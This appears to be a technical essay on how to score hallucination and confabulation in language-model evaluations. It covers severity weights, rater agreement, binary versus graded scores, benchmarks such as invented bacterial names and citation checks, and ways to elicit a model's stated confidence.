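A long text can contain several errors of different severity, so the evaluator needs a way to add them up. Translation researchers have a well-developed method for this, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A rater highlights each error and assigns it a category, such as accuracy or terminology, and a severity. Each severity level has a number of penalty points, and the score is the total for all the errors, usually adjusted for length.

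In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply MQM to news translations. A major error (an actual mistake) added 5 penalty points, a minor error (a small imperfection) added 1, and a neutral error (a matter of taste) added 0. Minor punctuation errors added 0.1, and a segment too garbled for raters to identify individual errors received 25. Three translators rated each segment, each marking at most five errors, and the researchers averaged their scores.

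The weighting had a large effect on the Chinese-to-English results. One human translation had more minor errors than any of the other nine translations but the second-best score, because it had so few major ones. Crowd workers who gave each segment a single overall rating had ranked it last of nine.

MQM schemes often include a "critical" level above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected the boundary between major and critical errors to be highly subjective. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of AI translations of memes, found no meaningful difference between the two levels. But Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, kept the critical level for translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, with weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25. This made sense because the models translated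 Galen's expository prose well but failed catastrophically on two passages full of rare drug terms. A critical level is probably only useful if some of the translations contain errors that severe.

Zainaldin and colleagues also decided against a separate category for hallucinations. They argued that raters have no practical way to tell a hallucination from any other misreading of the Greek, and that fluent hallucinations are always specific errors of terminology or content. Under their scheme, raters judge how badly the passage misrepresents Galen.

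The Reference Hallucination Score applies the same kind of weighting to citations. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, developed it after surveying two librarians and 23 physicians. Errors in the title, journal, authors and DOI (the code that identifies an article online) add 2 points each. A wrong date, a wrong link and a lack of relevance to the question add 1 point each, so the worst possible score is 11.

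Aljamaan and colleagues asked six chatbots for ten references for each of ten medical prompts. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had a median score of 11, Perplexity had 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace each had 1. Bard produced no references. These products have since changed so much that the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

The score is a weighted count of faulty fields, which is only loosely related to how much the chatbot invented. A misspelled title adds as many points as a nonexistent one, and a missing DOI adds as many as a false one. A real article with a misspelled title, author and journal and no DOI would score 8, which is worse than Perplexity's median, although a reader could probably still find it.

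Missing answers also complicate the comparison. Bing made fewer field errors than Perplexity (374 versus 404), but it supplied fewer references (70 versus 95), so it averaged more errors per reference (5.3 versus 4.3).

### Partial credit for true but coarser answers

The scales so far distinguish between false answers, but true answers can also differ, because some are less precise than the question asks for. If BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998, "October 1998" and "1998" are both true but tell the reader less. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), by Yona and colleagues, describes GRANOLA, a way of giving such answers partial credit.

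The evaluator lists the acceptable answers from the most to the least precise. An answer that matches any of them counts as accurate. Every answer also gets a score for informativeness, which is exp(−λ(*i* − 1)) if it matches the *i*th answer on the list and 0 if it matches none. The evaluator chooses λ, which controls how quickly this score falls. With λ at 0.7, the full date scores 1, the month and year about 0.50, and the year alone about 0.25.

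Accuracy and informativeness stay separate, so a model that always gives vague answers would have high accuracy and low informativeness. However, GRANOLA compares answers using an F1 score, which for short answers normally measures how many words they share, so a wrong answer can count as a match. The false answer "2 October 1998" shares two of three words with the correct full date, for an F1 score of 0.67, but it scores 0.80 against "October 1998". If the evaluator accepts any match above 0.7, the wrong date gets half credit for containing the right month and year. The evaluator should therefore check separately that the answer doesn't contradict the reference.

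### Building a rubric

A rubric, the written instructions raters follow when they assign grades, should define each level by things a rater can observe. "Near miss" is too vague for a launch date, but "right year, wrong day or month" is clear. "Wrong year" can then define a substantive error, and a fabrication can be a service that raters can't find in any of the sources named in the rubric. The raters' instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of translation ratings, are less precise. They describe a major error as "Seriously changed meaning, difficult to read, decreases usability". A rater could easily meet a sentence that is hard to read but keeps its meaning, and this description doesn't make clear whether that is a major error.

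Each level also needs anchor examples, which are real or invented answers with the correct grade attached. The most useful anchors are close to a boundary between levels, such as an answer with the right day and month but the wrong year. The rubric should also list the kinds of error raters should look for. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into otherwise unchanged medical answers. Evaluation with ordinary rubrics missed clinically relevant hallucinations. Adding the error types to the rubric improved detection, but the researchers had to know those types in advance, so a rubric may still miss an unfamiliar kind of error.

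Two raters should then grade the same answers independently, without knowing which model wrote each answer or what confidence it stated. For instance, Zainaldin and colleagues hid the model names and shuffled all 60 translations before the human evaluation.

The share of identical grades is the simplest measure of agreement, but raters will agree on some answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected if each rater's grades were shuffled at random among the answers. On an ordered scale, confusing a near miss with a fabrication is worse than confusing it with a substantive error. Ordinary kappa treats these disagreements alike, while weighted kappa gives more weight to larger ones.

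Suppose two raters grade 20 wrong answers from 1 to 3. Here are two invented sets of results.

| First rater | Second rater | Answers in set 1 | Answers in set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The raters agree on 15 of 20 answers in both sets, and ordinary kappa is 0.61 in both. In set 1 all five disagreements are one grade apart, so the average distance between the two grades is 5/20, or 0.25. In set 2 four disagreements are two grades apart and one is a single grade apart, for an average of 9/20, or 0.45. Matching the two raters' grades at random would give an average distance of 0.81 in either set. Weighted kappa is

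κ = 1 − (observed average distance) / (average distance expected by chance)

This gives 0.69 for set 1 and 0.44 for set 2. Some researchers square the distances, which would change the values to 0.78 and 0.26, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the report states which method it uses. The plain percentage of agreement is also worth reporting, because when almost every error is minor, chance agreement is high and kappa can be low even if raters rarely differ. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* reports this percentage alongside both forms of kappa.

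Perfect agreement is not a realistic target. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of MQM raters of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, even though the raters were professional translators. Low agreement on a pilot sample usually means that the definitions need revising, and finding this out before grading the whole set saves a lot of work.

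The evaluator also needs a rule for resolving the disagreements that remain. Asgari and colleagues had a senior clinician decide, while Freitag and colleagues averaged the raters' scores. Averaging is reasonable for penalty points, but if one rater chooses "near miss" and another chooses "fabrication", the average is "substantive error", which neither rater chose. For grades like these, it is better to have a third person decide.

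Agreement between repeated runs of one model is much weaker evidence. In *HALAS* (2026), a data set of errors by speech-recognition systems, GPT-4o mini graded each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe five times, and *HALAS* kept the most common grade. The five runs agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) above 0.79. This shows that the model's grades are stable, but five runs of one model share systematic errors, so the evaluator still needs human grades for a sample.

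### How the weights decide the ranking

To turn grades into one score, the evaluator gives each grade a weight and averages the weights over all answers, counting correct ones as 0. Model A has four errors at grade 2, while Model B has three at grade 1 and one at grade 3. The table applies several sets of weights to these errors, and lower scores are better. All the weights except those in the first row come from translation. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compares four of the sets, and the last row is from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation (2024).

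| Weights for grades 1, 2 and 3 | Model A, per answer | Model B, per answer | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | B |
| 1, 5, 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | B |
| 1, 3, 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Tie |
| 1, 5, 15 | 2.0 | 1.8 | B |
| 1, 5, 25 | 2.0 | 2.8 | A |
| 50, 150, 1,500 | 60 | 165 | A |

The models are the same in every row. An evaluator who picked the weights after seeing the grades could make either model win, so the weights should be fixed and published beforehand. Using the grade numbers 1, 2 and 3 as weights is also a choice, because it assumes that a fabrication is exactly three times as bad as a near miss.

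A good way to choose weights is to ask how many near misses a user would accept to avoid one fabrication. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, one fabrication counts as much as 25 near misses. The resulting scores can be surprising. Zainaldin and colleagues subtract the penalty points per 100 words from 100, so one critical error in a 215-word passage lowers the score by about 12 points. If the passage had no other errors, it would score 88, which is in their "low pass" band. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can fail any text that contains a critical error.

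Freitag and colleagues chose their weights differently. They tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5, which best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. This is a sensible statistical criterion, but it doesn't show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

Weights can also lead evaluators to misinterpret a score. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* assigns 5 points to a major error and divides the total points by the number of text units. It describes a score of 1 as one major error per unit, but its formula gives a score of 5 in that case.

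Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which model ranks higher. To check, the evaluator can count each model's errors at grade 1 or worse, at grade 2 or worse, and at grade 3. If one model has fewer errors on at least one count and no more on the others, it ranks higher under any weights that rise with the grade. A and B both have four errors at grade 1 or worse. A has four at grade 2 or worse and B has one, but at grade 3 A has none and B has one. Each model is ahead on one count, so their ranking depends on the weights. The Reference Hallucination Score is less sensitive to the weights. The average scores per reference would still put the five chatbots in the same order if every faulty field counted for one point. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* uses a simplified version of the score with one point per error.

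### When a severity grade already contains confidence

Some severity scales also reflect how confident an answer sounds. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed models images with a crucial detail missing, such as a name badge with illegible text, and asked for the missing detail with increasing insistence. GPT-4o-mini then graded each response from 1 to 5 without seeing the image. The scale deliberately combines how confidently the unsupported content is stated with how specific it is. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended the work to nine models and published an example answer for every level.

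| Grade | Type of response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | "the name is unreadable" |
| 2 | Describes only what is visible | The word "POLICE" elsewhere on the badge |
| 3 | Hedged or indirect claim | "maybe it says John" |
| 4 | Confident, specific claim | "the name is Smith" |
| 5 | Confident claim with invented detail | "JORDAN written in white capital letters" |

The answers at grades 3 and 4 each invent a single name and differ only in the word "maybe". Jiang and colleagues have a reasonable motive for grading them differently, since a hedged guess and an elaborate false claim carry different risks for the user. If an evaluator reports only the grade, combining severity and confidence in it may be fine.

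Giving a hedged error a lower severity grade becomes a problem when the evaluator also multiplies the grade by stated confidence to make confident errors count for more, because this counts the hedge twice. Suppose a model invents the name Smith twice, once with "maybe" and a stated confidence of 40%, and once flatly with 90%. If the hedged answer gets grade 3 and the flat one gets grade 4, the scores are 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, which makes the second error three times as bad. If both answers get grade 4 for the same invented name, the scores are 1.6 and 3.6, which makes the second error 2.25 times as bad.

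The combined scale also has no obvious grade for some answers. For example, "Maybe it says JORDAN in white capital letters" is hedged, like a grade 3 answer, but gives invented details, like a grade 5 answer.

To grade severity separately from stated confidence, an evaluator can remove the hedges before raters see the answers and record them as low confidence, so that "Maybe it says John" becomes "it says John". Words such as "around" should usually stay, because "around 10:10" is a less precise claim about the time, not necessarily a less confident one. The evaluator can check whether tone still affects the grades by giving raters a few claims in both hedged and unhedged form. If the rubric measures only content, both forms should get the same grade.

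Error frequency can affect a severity score in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues report a hallucination rate and an average grade separately, but they average the grades over all responses, including refusals at grade 1. A model that rarely invents anything will therefore have a low average even if its few inventions are elaborate. Averaging the grades of only the fabricated responses would have kept severity separate from frequency. The paper's figures for one model, InternVL2.5-8B, are also hard to reconcile. The results table gives a hallucination rate of 14.4% and an average grade of 1.13, but if 14.4% of responses had been at grade 3 or above, the average would have been at least 1.29. The text gives the rate as 3.42%, which fits, so either the table is wrong or the rule used to calculate the rate classified many responses differently from the model that assigned the grades.

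## Where binary and graded scores disagree, and which to use

A binary score measures how often a model confabulates. An average severity grade combines the frequency of errors with their severity, because it equals the error rate multiplied by the average grade of the errors. In the running example, models A and B both have an error rate of 0.4, but A's errors have an average grade of 2 and B's have an average grade of 1.5, so their overall averages are 0.8 and 0.6. A model that made eight near misses in ten answers, each graded 1, would also average 0.8, despite making twice as many errors as A.

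### Moving the cut

To turn grades into a binary mark, the evaluator chooses a cut, the lowest grade that counts as an error.

| Lowest grade that counts as an error | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (near miss) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 (substantive error) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 (fabrication) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the three rates | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The sums always equal the average grades. A near miss counts as an error at one cut, a substantive error at two and a fabrication at all three, so adding the rates counts each error as many times as its grade. For other weights, the evaluator multiplies each rate by the increase in weight at that cut and adds the results. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the increases are 1, 4 and 20, and B scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.8.

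A binary score is a graded score with all the weight on one cutoff. The two can rank models differently only when the order of the models changes from one cutoff to another, or when models tie at the cutoff the evaluator chose.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to automatic judges. It treats a scale as a series of thresholds on an underlying quality, so a scale with two grades has only one threshold. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) points out that pass/fail marks hide how far each response was from the threshold, and recommends keeping at least three grades. He is mainly concerned with judges whose marks serve as rewards in training, but pass/fail marks lose the same information in an evaluation.

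Changing the threshold for a binary score sometimes changes the headline figure without changing which group has the higher rate. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often edited prompts made a model's hallucinations more severe, using 1,000 test cases. The severity score rose in 81.6% of cases, by at least 10 points in 77.6% and by at least 20 in 70.8%. Any of these could have been the published success rate. But one of the two types of hallucination in the study had the higher rate at all three thresholds, and at two further thresholds based on the final score.

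### Fifty-seven models and 200 invented species

The cut mattered much more in a test from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany that used invented bacterial names. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 species names, 50 of each of four kinds: pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), imitation Latin ("Solispira lumina"), a real genus with an invented species name ("Mycobacterium ferrum"), and an invented genus with a real species name ("Temporibacter coli").

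The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each species as "extensive", "moderate", "limited" or "NA". The prompt told models to answer "NA" if the species wasn't real or they had no information about it, so "NA" was the only correct answer. Of 11,399 responses, 7,526 were "NA", 3,835 (33.6%) claimed some knowledge, and 38 were technical failures.

*Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a web page by Münch, Safaei and colleagues about the same test, gives the range of results at two cutoffs.

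| Answers that count as confabulation | Lowest rates | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Moderate" or "extensive" | 0–0.5% (frontier systems) | About 65% |
| "Limited", "moderate" or "extensive" | About 0.5% | About 92% |

With 200 names, 0.5% is one name. GPT-5 failed to reject five names and Grok 4 eight. If both are among the frontier systems in the first row, at most one of each model's failures was a claim of moderate or extensive knowledge. In that case, the first row alone would barely distinguish either model from one that rejected every name.

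Whether "limited" should count is debatable. The web page defines it as "I know only basic facts or context", which is false if the species doesn't exist. But the prompt used to get these results defined it by how much research exists, with criteria such as fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome, so a model might choose "limited" because it assumed the species was obscure. That is still an error when "NA" is available, though a milder one than claiming extensive knowledge.

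The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The small model llama-3-8b-instruct failed on 98% of the names when the prompt had no "NA" option, 97.5% when it included one, and 74% when it also defined each level in detail.

### Two very different models with the same score

To put the models on one scale, Münch and colleagues give 3 points for "NA" or a refusal, 2 for "limited", 1 for "moderate" and 0 for "extensive", and average the points over all the names. Here are two invented models that both score 2.0:

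| Behaviour | Average score | Claims any knowledge | Claims moderate or extensive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "limited" every time | 2.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses two-thirds of the names and claims extensive knowledge of the rest | 2.0 | 33% | 33% |

One model never recognizes an invented name. The other usually does, but when it doesn't, its answer gets the worst score on the scale. The second model does better than the first if "limited" counts as an error, and worse if it doesn't. An evaluator who saw only the two average scores would have no reason to suspect any difference between the models.

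The graded score is also generous, giving two-thirds of the available points to a model that answers "limited" every time and is never correct. The worst model on the stricter count, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, claimed some knowledge of 92% of the names. If all those answers were "limited", it would score 2.08. If 65% of its answers were "extensive", about the most the published range allows, it would score 0.78. The binary rate alone can't show where its score falls between the two.

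The researchers' overall ranking uses each model's average score on all three prompts, including the one that doesn't offer "NA". On that prompt, a model that follows the instructions can score at most 2, while one that ignores them and refuses gets 3.

A deeper limitation is that the grade depends on how much the model claims to know. Münch and colleagues didn't grade descriptions of *Solispira lumina*, so a model that claimed limited knowledge might have gone on to invent more detail than one that claimed extensive knowledge. They describe the labels as severities in one place and as a measure of confidence in another, and the second seems more accurate.

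Models also use the labels differently. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 3,884 real species, gpt-4o-mini labelled its knowledge "extensive" for 1,391 and gpt-4 for only 111. The researchers suggest that smaller models may overestimate their knowledge or have a different threshold for "extensive". If the thresholds differ, a difference in average grade between two models could partly reflect how they use the word.

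*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used binary scoring for model responses about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, counting any response other than an abstention as a hallucination. Six fairly small models hallucinated at an average rate of 16.2% when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The Helmholtz prompt is closer to the first kind of question because it mentions that the species may not be real, so its rates may understate how often the models tested with it would invent details if simply asked what a species looked like.

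A test that uses only invented names also rewards excessive caution, because a model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score. Its results are therefore hard to interpret without scores on real names. GPT-5-nano rejected 99.5% of the invented names, the best result, but it also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. Jung and Gonen similarly found that models that often abstained on invented concepts also abstained relatively often on real ones.

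Researchers disagree about how well tests on invented subjects predict errors on obscure but real ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts are a useful proxy for rare ones. But in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked 350 short questions and found that models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and research papers than on little-known real ones. They attribute this to the model having seen traces of the real item, which gives a guess some chance of being right. The two studies tested mostly different models, which may account for some of the disagreement. For stronger models, at least, a good result on invented names is only weak evidence of how they will do on obscure real ones.

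### When errors differ in kind

The main part of HalluHard tests longer answers with citations. Fan and colleagues ask two yes-or-no questions about each claim, whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A "no" to either makes the claim a hallucination, and partial support counts as "no". One of their examples is a model's description of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The source is real and SimpleQA does cover diverse topics, but it deliberately avoids answers that change over time, so the whole claim counts as a hallucination.

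The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. In each of the first three subjects, the researchers ran 100 conversations per model and sampled up to five claims from each answer, or up to 1,500 claims per model. An automatic judge checked the claims by searching the web and, where necessary, reading the full text of the cited source. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions and failed the whole answer if it found one.

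To check the judge, two postgraduate students marked just over 120 research claims from ten answers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of source marks and 92.5% of support marks. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of source marks and 87.9% of support marks. This agreement is good for such a laborious task, but the sample was small and came from one subject.

Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search. These averages combine a share of claims in three subjects with a share of whole answers in programming, so they don't measure a single kind of rate. They also obscure cases where search didn't help, such as programming, where Opus's rate rose slightly from 25.7% to 29.0%.

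The separate marks are more informative. The table gives the results for research questions. The last column is the overall rate minus the rate of faulty references, because a claim that fails despite a sound reference must have failed on support. This assumes that all the published rates cover the same claims.

| Model | Claims that fail either check | Faulty reference | Sound reference that doesn't support the claim |
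|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search improved both models on the single label, but in different ways. Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's gain came from citing fewer faulty references. Its share of claims with a sound reference that didn't support them hardly changed. Opus halved that share and also cited fewer faulty references. The difference matters a lot to readers because an unsupported claim with a real source is harder to catch than an invented source.

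Even two yes-or-no marks miss some differences. Under the instructions for legal citations, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, so a real case with the wrong page number gets the same mark as an invented case. A severity grade, or a third yes-or-no question about whether the source exists, would separate them.

### What each kind of score does better

Binary marks are usually easier to reproduce. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) chose them partly for this reason, citing earlier findings that raters agree more often on yes-or-no judgements. It also chose them because each point can be traced to a specific feature of a response. With a finer scale, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found only moderate agreement between two automatic judges on individual scores. More grades don't necessarily make automatic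 judges agree more with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between human and model raters depends on the scale and was highest on a 0-to-5 scale.

A binary score also needs no weights and is easy to explain, for example as "12% of answers contained an error." *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes an overall severity score to capture partial errors, but as a supplement, because the severity score is harder to interpret.

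Binary marks also leave less room for lenience. On a graded scale, a rater who dislikes failing an answer can choose a middle grade, and the average may then look respectable. With only two marks, the rater has to either pass or fail the answer. This only helps if the threshold for passing is strict. A binary rule that counts "limited" answers about invented bacteria as acceptable is still lenient.

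Grades are worth the extra work when errors differ a lot in the harm they can do. A wrong page number and an invented court case could both make a claim "incorrect", but only the invented case is likely to embarrass a lawyer in court. Binary marks lose that difference, however many are collected. An evaluator can convert grades to binary marks later, using whatever threshold a reader prefers.

It is possible to get much of the benefit of both by building the grade from yes-or-no questions. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) did this in a contest to match text with the job skills it implies. A model answered four binary questions about each match, and the answers determined the grade. This worked better than asking the same model for a grade directly, judging by a sample that people had checked without knowing which method produced which grade. For the launch dates in the running example, three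 questions would be enough:

1. Does the service exist? If not, the grade is 3.
2. Is the year right? If not, the grade is 2.
3. Are the day and month right? If not, the grade is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

Raters can disagree about one question without disagreeing about the others, so the evaluator can also see which part of the rubric needs work.

### Do grades separate models with fewer questions?

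A common argument for grades is that they carry more information per answer, which in some cases lets an evaluator tell two models apart with fewer answers. If severity followed a bell curve and one model's curve were shifted slightly from the other's, binary scores split at the middle would need about 1.57 times as many answers as the full measurements. Real grades of confabulation rarely follow a bell curve, because often most answers are correct and score 0.

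The number of questions depends on both the gap between the models and the noise in the score. Let *d* be the difference between two models' average scores, and let *v* be the sum of the variances of their scores on single questions. If each model answers *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is √(*v* / *n*), treating the models' answers as independent. For the gap to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for taking it seriously, the evaluator needs

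*n* = 4*v* / *d*²

The table applies this to models A and B, assuming their error rates in the running example hold for any number of questions.

| Score | Gap *d* | Variance *v* | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, all errors count | 0 | 0.48 | No number is enough |
| Binary, grade 2 or worse | 0.3 | 0.33 | 15 |
| Binary, grade 3 only | 0.1 | 0.09 | 36 |
| Average with weights 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 180 |
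| Average with weights 1, 5, 25 | 0.8 | 60.96 | 381 |

The grades easily beat the usual binary score, which can't separate the models at all. But a binary score with the cut at grade 2 needs only 15 questions, one-twelfth as many as the average grade. Heavy weights for fabrications widen the gap between A and B, but they increase the noise even more because the result then depends on a few rare answers. (An evaluator who picked the cut at grade 2 after seeing these results would be cheating, for the same reason as one who picked the weights afterwards.)

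Published evidence is mixed. In *Grading the Unannotated*, the gap between the best systems and the baselines was two to three times wider with grades than with binary marks. The two methods' rankings of the top twelve teams were nearly unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). The winner under one method came between 12th and 16th under the other. But a wider gap reduces the number of questions needed only if the noise doesn't grow as much. The paper also tested retrieval of job skills, which is a different task from stating facts.

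*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* provides evidence against the claim that binary and graded scores rank models differently. It compared scales with 2, 4, 7 and 10 points, and the order of the models and the statistically significant differences between them were the same on all four. Jiang and colleagues tested nine models on images with missing details, and their results also count against the claim, although some of the figures in their table are doubtful. Ranking their models by hallucination rate and by average grade gives the same order, except that the top two swap places.

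Graded scores don't seem to always reduce the number of questions needed. An evaluator can check with little effort by grading a pilot sample and calculating *d* and *v* for each candidate score, and can then settle on a score before collecting the main data.

### Choosing a score by its purpose

Whether to use binary or graded scores depends on what the result is for. Whatever the purpose, it is sensible to grade at least a sample of the errors, then decide how much of that detail is needed.

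**Ranking models.** A binary score with a strict, published cut is a good default because other people can repeat it without agreeing on weights. The evaluator should then check whether the models stay in the same order at the other cuts. If they do, the ranking is fairly secure. If they don't, as with A and B, the evaluator should report that each model is better at avoiding a different kind of error, which a single ranking would hide. When the results include both wrong answers and abstentions, the evaluator also needs an error penalty.

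When approving a system for medical use, relying on an average of any kind is risky. Suppose one system makes 200 minor errors and one dangerous error per 1,000 notes, while another makes 100 minor errors and five dangerous ones. With weights of 1 and 25, both total 225 points, but a hospital has good reason to prefer the first. It is safer to set a separate limit for each grade of error and reject any system that exceeds one.

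The limit for dangerous errors determines how many responses the evaluator needs. If a system's true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no dangerous errors in 299 independent responses would be just under 5%, so a clean result on that many is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 responses with no dangerous errors. A pilot of 50 notes with no dangerous errors is weak evidence that the rate is below either limit, even if the average grade is high.

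**Tracking one model over time.** Graded scores are most useful for comparing versions of a model, because an update can change the severity of errors without changing their number. If fabrications turn into near misses, a strict binary score won't show the improvement. Scoring each type of failure separately helps for the same reason, as the effect of web search on GPT-5.2-thinking's citations shows. The evaluator should keep the questions, prompts, rubric and judge the same. If the judge has to change, the new one should re-score a sample of old responses, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the model.

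Whichever score evaluators choose, they should also report how many answers received each grade, how many were abstentions, and how many failed for technical reasons. Münch and colleagues chart the grades for all 57 models, showing "NA", "limited", "moderate" and "extensive" answers separately for each kind of invented name. Readers who disagree with the evaluator's cutoff or weights can use the counts to apply their own. The counts also distinguish a model that always answers "limited" from one that answers "extensive" for a third of the names and "NA" for the rest, although both average 2.0.

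## Asking a model how confident it is

In the running example, every answer from models A and B came with a percentage. Chatbots rarely give one unless asked, and the way the evaluator asks affects the number. The evaluator has to decide whether to request a number or a word, whether to request it with the answer or afterwards, how much text each confidence rating covers, and how close an answer must be to count as right.

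### Choosing the form of the request

Confidence stated as a number can be scored directly, but a word such as "likely" must first be assigned a probability, and people disagree about what that should be. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) took the probabilities from a survey of 123 people on social media. It also tested using the share of answers that had proved correct for each phrase on a separate set of questions. This often made the confidence more accurate, but the resulting number is the evaluator's estimate, not what the model stated. Defining the phrases in the request is simpler. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points.

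An evaluator who asks for a number also has to choose a scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) compared five scales on seven models and found that a 0-to-20 scale best separated right answers from wrong ones. The gain over a 0-to-100 scale was only 0.03 to 0.08 on a ratio with an ideal value of 1. The paper defines the ratio's numerator and denominator by almost the same formula, so it's hard to know what the gain means. A 0-to-20 scale is worth trying, but percentages are easier to compare with other people's results.

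Asking for confidence in the same response as the answer takes only one call to the model. Asking afterwards takes a second call, but it can't change the answer, and it works on answers collected months ago. The model is then judging a piece of text, and its stated confidence may depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by placing the same multiple-choice answer either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and concludes that models are overconfident in their own responses. An evaluator who asks afterwards should attribute the answers in the same way throughout.

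A single confidence value for a long answer is ambiguous. If a biography contains seven claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is only 48%. A model could reasonably give either figure, so it is better to ask for its confidence in each claim.

The same problem arises with near misses. A model that answers "2 October 1998" might be 40% sure of the exact date and 95% sure of the year, so the request should state what the marker will accept. The evaluator can also ask for both figures and check that the one for the year is at least as high, because the full date can't be right unless the year is.

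| Form | Sample request |
|---|---|
| Number, with the answer | Answer the question. On the next line, give the chance, from 0% to 100%, that your answer matches the reference answer. |
| Word, with the answer | Answer the question. Then pick one: very unlikely to be right (0–20%), unlikely (20–40%), even (40–60%), likely (60–80%), very likely (80–100%). |
| Number, afterwards | Here is a question and the answer you gave. Without changing the answer, give the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it is correct. |
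| One number per claim | Write five facts about this person, one per line. After each, give the chance that it is true. |
| Exact and within a tolerance | Give the launch date. Then give the chance that the full date is right and the chance that the year is right. |

### Three other measures of confidence

Researchers also use "confidence" for token probability, agreement among repeated answers and hedging, which all measure something different from stated confidence.

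Token probability is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer while generating them. It is easiest to interpret in a multiple-choice test, where the evaluator can read off the probability of each option's letter. In free text, the model divides the probability among different wordings of the same answer. Many companies don't disclose token probabilities.

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the original. Like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

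Hedging is the uncertainty a reader can see in the prose, such as "probably" or "I think".

Suppose a model gives "2 October 1998" in ten runs out of ten, with no hedge and a token probability of 70%, but states a confidence of 40% when asked. These results don't contradict each other. The agreement between runs shows that the model will probably repeat the answer, and the lack of a hedge means that a reader would get no warning. Only testing can settle which measure best predicts whether the answer is right. The measures aren't interchangeable, since stated confidence and token probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested.

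### Evidence from 2023 and 2026

Tian and colleagues made an early case for asking models to state their confidence. They tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on trivia, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. On trivia, ChatGPT's calibration error (lower is better) was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for what they call the model's probabilities. They estimated those probabilities from agreement among ten sampled answers because many companies didn't disclose token probabilities.

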